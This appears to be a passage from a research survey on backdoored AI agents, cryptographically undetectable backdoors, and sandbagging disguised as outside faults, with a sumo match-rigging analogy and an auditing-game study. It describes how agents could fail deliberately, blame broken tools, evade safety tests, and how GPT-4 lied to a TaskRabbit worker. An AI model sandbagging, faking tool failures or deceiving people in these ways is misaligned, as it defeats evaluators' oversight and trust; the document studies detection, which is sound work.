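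In each game, they tested the method on 50 backdoored agents and 50 ordinary ones, and it found a trigger in every backdoored agent and in no ordinary one. Gleave and colleagues' adversary did succeed against an ordinary runner, but it acted throughout the match, whereas the opponent in these tests had to cause a collapse with a few steps and then stop. A negative result therefore suggests that no short signal makes the agent collapse, but an adversary might still be able to exploit the agent.

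A developer who knows about the test can train the agent to fail more slowly. Guo and colleagues tried this with one agent in each of four games, and all four escaped detection. But the backdoor became less effective, and in three of the games the triggered agents failed barely more often than ordinary ones.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with a tree search through possible sequences of opponent actions. The search needs a simulator and the agent's responses, but not the agent's weights. Besides the robots, the paper tests backdoored controllers for a simulated mobile phone network, some of which respond to their triggers more readily than others. The table gives the share of searches that found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

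| Backdoored agent | Random actions | Guo and colleagues' method | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal, humanlike | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, usually responds | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, sometimes responds | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Tree search was much better at finding backdoors that rarely responded, but it still missed about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no such search can cover every sequence. Random actions did as well as the trained opponent against the four-legged robots, further evidence that trained triggers can be broad.

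They also use the triggers they find to protect an agent during play. When an opponent's action resembles a known trigger, a short search chooses the agent's next move. This raised the humanlike agent's win rate under attack from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent. An agent without a backdoor won 47.0 per cent, so the search probably improved the agent's general play as well as countering the backdoor.

The method counts any sequence of opponent actions that makes the agent do badly as a trigger, and this can include the actions of an adversarial policy. It found no triggers in ordinary agents in these experiments, but if it found one in an agent of unknown origin, an investigator would still have to work out whether anyone had planted it.

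A developer could also make a trigger too rare to find by search. In the coin-matching game, suppose an agent tosses a hidden coin each round until its opponent shows one particular sequence of 40 sides, and then alternates heads and tails. An opponent who knows this wins every round after giving the signal. A tester who showed random sides for 100 rounds would find the sequence with probability at most 61 × 2^-40, or about one in 18 billion. Guided search would not help, because showing part of the sequence does not change how the agent plays. The tester could find the sequence by reading the agent's program, but for some models cryptography can prevent even that.

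### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm secretly keeps a key that it can use to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The altered application is an adversarial example that the firm deliberately made possible.

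To define "undetectable", they compare an honest training procedure with a backdoored one. Suppose an examiner receives a classifier from one of the two and has to say which procedure produced it. The examiner's advantage is

| P(says "backdoored" if it is backdoored) - P(says "backdoored" if it is honest) |

An examiner's advantage ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for always being right. The two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient examiner has an advantage so close to zero that it is useless in practice. An examiner is efficient if their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The classifiers can still give opposite answers to some inputs, as long as no efficient examiner can tell which kind of classifier they have.

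Suppose the honest training procedure always produces a robust classifier, meaning one with no adversarial examples. A malicious trainer could use a different procedure that produces classifiers with an adversarial example close to every input, and no efficient test could tell these classifiers from robust ones. The proof depends on what the examiner can see and on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in any feasible time.

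With query access, the examiner can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can plant a backdoor that such an examiner can't detect, under any training procedure. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Someone who reads the program may notice the check but still can't work out an input that would pass it.

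An examiner with full access also sees the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability in this case for only two kinds of network, both of which have a single layer between input and output and random weights in the first layer. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

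*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the full-access result to some networks with many layers. The first layer must be random and fixed, and must compress the input, while the later layers must roughly preserve distances. An examiner then has only a small advantage in detecting the backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor creates a different kind of adversarial example, in which two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, for one of the earlier full-access backdoors, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those found with it, so the key may give the trainer no special power.

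### What an investigator can still do

These theorems concern a malicious trainer and are not evidence that any particular failing model has a backdoor. If an efficient test gives the same results for honest and backdoored models, then by Bayes' rule its result doesn't change the odds that a model is backdoored. An investigator then has to rely on other evidence, such as who trained the model and what they stood to gain.

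The theorems also assume an examiner who has not yet seen the backdoor in use. In the full-access version for one of the two kinds of network, the trainer triggers the backdoor by adding the same key to any input. Anyone who has both an original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then try it on unrelated inputs. If the key changed the answer every time, that would be strong evidence of a backdoor. The signature version reveals less, because seeing altered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

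Another reply is that the user can verify the training process instead of testing the finished model. Cryptographic methods allow a trainer to prove that they followed an agreed procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers, or the user must supply them, because a trainer can plant a full-access backdoor by changing only those numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach suits a user who is only renting computing power, since one who relies on the trainer's expertise may have no agreed procedure to check against.

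A user can also neutralise some backdoors without detecting them, by adding random noise to many copies of an input and averaging the classifier's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the noise is large enough relative to an alteration, the alteration cannot change the result much. More noise makes the classifier less accurate, and a trainer who knows how much the user will add can design a backdoor that uses larger alterations. The proof does not apply directly to agents like those in BackdooRL, because an opponent that stands still for 30 steps is not making a small change to an input.

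Further training is not a general solution either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but does not change under ordinary gradient-based training. They do not prove that their full-access backdoors can survive retraining in this way.

Defenders are better off when the attacker can only tamper with training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who teaches a model its trigger rule only through the labels on training examples. If the model can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

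The proof assumes that the defender already has correctly labeled examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. Someone checking a new model usually has no such examples. An investigator with records of many triggered failures might be able to reconstruct the rule, but only after the backdoor has done damage.

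## Deliberate underperformance presented as an outside fault

A developer can design a backdoored agent to look like the victim of an adversary. An agent could also create this impression itself, by failing on purpose and making the failure look like someone else's doing. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is hardest to detect when an observer can blame an opponent, a broken tool or an unfair test. A student who hands in a half-finished exam invites questions about her effort, but if she has secretly taken the battery out of her calculator, her teacher may accept the dead calculator as the explanation.

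### Why the record does not expose the excuse

Suppose an AI agent fails 30 of 100 programming tasks, and the log contains a tool error before each failure. The tool may be faulty, or whenever the agent wants to fail, it may send the tool a command that cannot work. If the log would look the same either way, an observer cannot tell from it which explanation is true, just as they could not from 100 losses in the coin-matching game.

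The excuse is also plausible because tools often break and opponents often play well, so most observers initially think an outside fault is much more likely than a plan to fail.

An agent that wants to lose could truthfully blame an adversary. It could adopt a weak policy, such as alternating between heads and tails, and let a real adversary exploit it. Changing the opponent or the payoff would not expose such an agent, so an investigator would have to find out why it adopted the policy.

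An agent only has to recognise some bad choices to fail on purpose or to score below chance. To blame the failure convincingly on an outside fault, it also has to know what a real fault would look like, because a tool that broke only on the tasks the agent had a reason to fail would soon attract attention. It must also predict what the observer can check and keep its story consistent from one occasion to the next.

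Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, cite evidence that leading language models can already behave differently during an evaluation and adjust their performance to resemble that of a weaker system. Having these abilities does not show that a model would use them to fail.

### Thrown bouts in sumo

An athlete who throws a match can attribute the loss to an opponent who was better that day. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, looked for thrown bouts among Japan's elite sumo wrestlers. They used more than 32,000 bouts, almost every one fought in the top ranks between January 1989 and January 2000.

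Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. He rises in the rankings if he wins eight or more and falls otherwise. A typical extra win is worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about 11, and Duggan and Levitt estimate that each place is worth about $3,000 a year. A wrestler who enters his last bout with seven wins therefore gains much more by winning than an opponent with eight wins gives up by losing, so the two have a reason to make a deal.

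If all the wrestlers were equally good and fought honestly, 19.6 per cent would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual figures were 12.2 per cent with seven and 26.0 per cent with eight. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win to reach eight won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points the day before. There was no excess on the eleventh day, when a single bout seldom decides whether a wrestler reaches eight wins.

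Suppose rigging explains the whole excess on the last day, and let x be the share of these bouts that the wrestlers rigged. The wrestler who needs the win gets it in every rigged bout and in half of the honest ones, so

x + (1 - x) / 2 = 0.75

and x = 0.5. Half of the bouts were rigged, yet an observer who picked one of these wins could be only two-thirds sure (0.5 / 0.75) that the loser had thrown it.

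A wrestler who needs a win may try harder, so a high win rate alone doesn't prove rigging. Duggan and Levitt therefore looked for situations where effort and collusion would lead to different results.

| Situation | Result for the wrestler who needed an eighth win |
|---|---|
| Tournaments held while the media were reporting on match-rigging | No detectable excess of wins |
| Opponent in the running for a prize | No detectable excess of wins |
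| Former wrestlers had called both men corrupt | Won 26 points more often than usual |
| Former wrestlers had called either man honest | No detectable excess of wins |
| Next meeting with the same opponent, after winning | Won about 10 points less often than before the deciding bout |
| Next meeting with the same opponent, after losing | Little change |

The prize result is the least informative, because an opponent who wants a prize also has a reason to try harder. But press coverage gives a wrestler no reason to make less effort when he needs a win. Extra effort in one bout also doesn't explain why the winner does unusually badly the next time he meets the same man, and then returns to normal. Duggan and Levitt conclude that wrestlers return part of the favor by losing the next bout. These losses offset only about two-thirds of the extra wins, so they think there must be other compensation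 too, perhaps cash, but they have no evidence of any.

A stronger opponent can explain any single loss, but that explanation becomes implausible when the opponent is stronger mainly in the bouts he needs to win and weaker the next time the two wrestlers meet. The study could show this because the wrestlers' incentive to lose changed from bout to bout, while the rules and the wrestlers stayed the same.

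Later changes in the incentive provided another test. *Corruption in Professional Sumo* (Dietl, Lang and Werner, 2008) reports that the special value of the eighth win disappeared between 2000 and 2003 and then returned. Rigging fell after January 2000 and reappeared between 2003 and 2006.

Direct proof came in February 2011, from text messages in which wrestlers arranged results. Police had found them on mobile phones seized during an investigation into a gambling scandal. Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, analysed 390,000 bouts and found that the wrestlers officials punished were, on average, the most involved in rigging. They detected no rigging among trainees, who have little to gain from it, or in the top divisions after the scandal. The statistical method had identified a real practice, but the messages were needed to prove which wrestlers had agreed to which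 results.

### A safety test that gives an agent a reason to fail

A threshold can distort other kinds of data too. Duggan and Levitt mention that in 1846 Adolphe Quetelet studied the recorded heights of Frenchmen called up for the army, which had a minimum height of 1.57 metres. He found too few men just above that height and too many below it, though nobody could tell from a single entry whether a man was really short.

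Safety tests of AI models can create a similar incentive, because a developer may restrict or retrain a model that shows too much dangerous ability. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, describe a mathematical agent in this position. In each of T rounds it chooses an action, which earns a random score, and a higher score means a more dangerous result. They assume that the agent wants high scores. If its total reaches a threshold, the testers stop it and it loses everything it has gained. If it stays below, it can act freely for another T' rounds. At any point in the test, the value of its best policy is

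expected reward in the rest of the test + P(staying below the threshold) × T' × μ

where μ is the average score of its most dangerous action. When T' is large, the second term matters most, and the agent chooses weaker actions to stay below the threshold. It sandbags without anyone telling it to.

In their example, the test lasts 50 rounds and each round scores between 0 and 90. The most dangerous of the five actions averages 78.4, while the least dangerous averages 2.4 and scores zero 95 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 1,000, the agent chose the most dangerous action for the first five to ten rounds and then mixed in less dangerous ones. With a threshold of 200, it started using the least dangerous action sooner and used it more often.

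To separate this agent from an incompetent one, Dyer and colleagues compare how well each explains the sequence of scores:

likelihood ratio = P(scores | always chooses the least dangerous action) / P(scores | sandbags optimally)

If the ratio exceeds a cut-off, the tester concludes that the agent is incompetent. With a higher cut-off, the tester clears fewer sandbaggers but wrongly accuses more incompetent agents of sandbagging. Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 records of each kind and plotted this trade-off for every cut-off, so there is no single error rate.

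With a threshold of 500, the test separated the two almost perfectly, even when the agent expected 10^200 free rounds. With thresholds of 200 and 100, it got worse as the agent expected more free rounds. At a threshold of 100 it became almost useless, though the paper is inconsistent about whether 100 free rounds are enough to cause this.

The end of the test helps to explain the difference. With n rounds left, no action can take the agent to the threshold if

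total so far + 90n < threshold

From then on, the agent risks nothing by choosing its most dangerous action, and its scores jump. An agent that values its release above everything else chooses the weakest action until it is safe to stop. With a threshold of 500 and a total of 120, it can stop four rounds before the end. With a threshold of 100, it can stop only in the last round, and only if it has scored zero in all 49 rounds before, which has a probability of about 8 per cent. In the other 92 per cent of tests it makes the same choices as the incompetent agent, so no analysis of the scores could tell them apart.

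A threshold of 100 would also be hard on harmless agents, because one that chose the weakest action in every round would still reach it more than half the time.

The test works only if the tester knows the probability of each score under each action, what threshold the agent believes applies, and how long the agent expects to be free. It also assumes that a sandbagger acts optimally and that an incompetent agent always chooses the weakest action. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might behave differently if it knew about the test. They suggest keeping agents from knowing how strict a test is or what will follow it.

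The model does not include outside faults. If the scoring program broke down in most rounds and returned zero, the record would look much like that of the weakest action, and the test would classify it as incompetence.

### What detectors caught, missed and wrongly flagged

Research on sandbagging in language models began with models that researchers had told to underperform. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, credit a 2024 paper by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with coining the term. In that paper, the researchers prompted a model to give a wrong answer if the right one might provide dangerous information. The model complied, although it answered correctly without the instruction.

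Later that year, Cameron Tice and colleagues tried adding random noise to the weights of models instructed or trained to sandbag. Dyer and colleagues report that small amounts of noise could raise such a model's score. Noise normally lowers a score, so an improvement suggests that the model was deliberately underperforming. The method requires access to the weights, which outside testers often don't have.

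In a harder test by Taylor and colleagues, one team prepared five language models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify the sandbaggers. A secret password in the prompt restored the sandbaggers' full ability, so the organisers could verify that they were underperforming. The password was thus a planted trigger that restored performance instead of removing it. The testers first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours, when they could also train the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

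| Model | Actual behaviour | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Did not sandbag | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Did not sandbag | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Did not sandbag | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the testers judged only Oak correctly, and afterwards they recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. In the second phase, they judged only Cedar and Maple correctly. Their percentages may exaggerate their confidence, because to win they had to assign at least 90 per cent to every sandbagger.

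The testers found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, but reading transcripts led them to suspect models that were doing their best. Yew was a small model disguised as a larger one, and the testers already had a copy of it as a trusted example. They expected more of Yew because it seemed larger, and became suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had failed. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9 per cent on a set of science questions as "possible calibration to appear neither suspiciously weak nor strong".

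Changing the prompt was no more reliable. Some prompts raised the scores of ordinary models as much as those of sandbaggers, even when the added text had nothing to do with the task. The testers also used simple classifiers, called probes, to check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but they also responded to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the testers didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

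Training a model on one correct example of a task worked best. It brought out all of Cedar's hidden ability, and tests after the game showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points. But Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so the gain from training overstated how much Oak had been hiding. Baobab and the trusted model also gained about 10 points each on some tasks. Honest models can also learn from an example, so improvement after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

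This matters less to someone who only needs to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on examples from the test to remove any sandbagging there may be. They do not estimate how often the methods would succeed, because they had only one team of testers and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game. In the trial game, the testers caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and accused no honest models.

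*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) also reports that success depends on the method and the model. A single prompt or added noise recovered little of what the models withheld about software flaws, while repeated questioning or further training recovered much more from many of the models, but not all.

Developers also check their own models for sandbagging. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety (Anthropic, 2026). *Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter by thezvi, quotes the card's description of a "lightweight" check, in which a model graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. According to the newsletter, Anthropic thinks a model that sandbagged would probably mention it at least once in its written reasoning. The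 newsletter's author replies that this may stop being true just when it matters most. Cedar sandbagged without leaving suspicious transcripts, so a clean result from such a check would be fairly weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". This judgement covers the model's overall behaviour and does not by itself show how well Anthropic could detect sandbagging.

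### Whether the models were only following instructions

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, often lacks proper controls. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

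Critics object that the 2024 sandbagging paper's results fit a more ordinary explanation, that models usually do what users tell them. Giving wrong answers on request does not show that a model has a goal of hiding its abilities.

In another experiment, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the test questions right. They did not tell it to fail, so it had to work out for itself that failing would serve the goal. It did worse than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This shows that a model can choose to fail in order to achieve a goal, but because the researchers supplied both the goal and the reason to fail, it doesn't show that a model would acquire such a goal by itself.

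One reply to the sceptics is that a misleading score is dangerous for an evaluator whatever its cause. A dishonest developer could instruct or train a model to fail a safety test, and Taylor and colleagues say their sandbaggers represent this case. This is a reason to study detection, but it does not show whether models sandbag on their own. Dyer and colleagues' mathematics does not show this either, because they assume that the agent wants to do dangerous things.

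Summerfield and colleagues, who do not rule out scheming, suggest checking whether models behave the same way when the story is harmless. For example, a model might waver between an instruction to recommend one dessert and another saying that a different dessert is better. If it wavers just as much between conflicting instructions about a safety test, there is less reason to see a hidden motive in its behavior on the test.

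### When a model blames something else

In a well-known test, GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, gave a false reason for a real inability. It could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, and it told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it was a blind person who needed help. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Without the full prompts, outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

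Oak comes closer to sandbagging with an outside excuse. It often failed the hacking exercises by sending its tools commands that did not work, which an observer could easily mistake for a problem with the tools. The testers noticed the pattern, but the ordinary model they used for comparison made similar mistakes. The other team had trained Oak to sandbag, so its failed commands are not evidence that it devised an excuse.

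Neither case shows a model choosing to fail and then inventing an outside cause. Observers may also mistake errors for deliberate acts. Summerfield and colleagues criticise a study of cheating at chess for counting some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opposing program, when they could have been ordinary bad moves.

If a model says that a tool failed, an investigator can first rerun the command and try one known to work. These tests may show that the tool was working, but not that the model lied, because it may have misread an error message or unknowingly written a faulty command. The claim is deceptive only if the model had reason to know it was false and made it to mislead.

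The investigator could then vary the incentive, which is the approach that exposed the sumo wrestlers. Suppose a capable agent can do each task without the tool, though less easily. The investigator breaks the tool in a random half of the tasks and, in a separately chosen random half, gives the agent something to gain by failing.

| Explanation | Tool works, nothing to gain | Tool works, something to gain | Tool broken, nothing to gain | Tool broken, something to gain |
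|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot do the tasks | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Can do them only with the tool | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Fails whenever it gains by failing | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Fails only when it also has an excuse | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

An agent that uses broken tools as cover will work around them when it has nothing to gain by failing, and give up when failing would benefit it. Its record on tasks where a tool is broken and failing benefits it would look innocent unless compared with its record on tasks where the tool works, failing brings no benefit, or both.

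A real agent would make mistakes in every column, so the investigator would need many tasks to see the difference. An agent that recognised the experiment could fail even when it had nothing to gain. A pattern that matches the last row could also come from simple obedience, because a model may take information about the benefits of failing as a request to fail.
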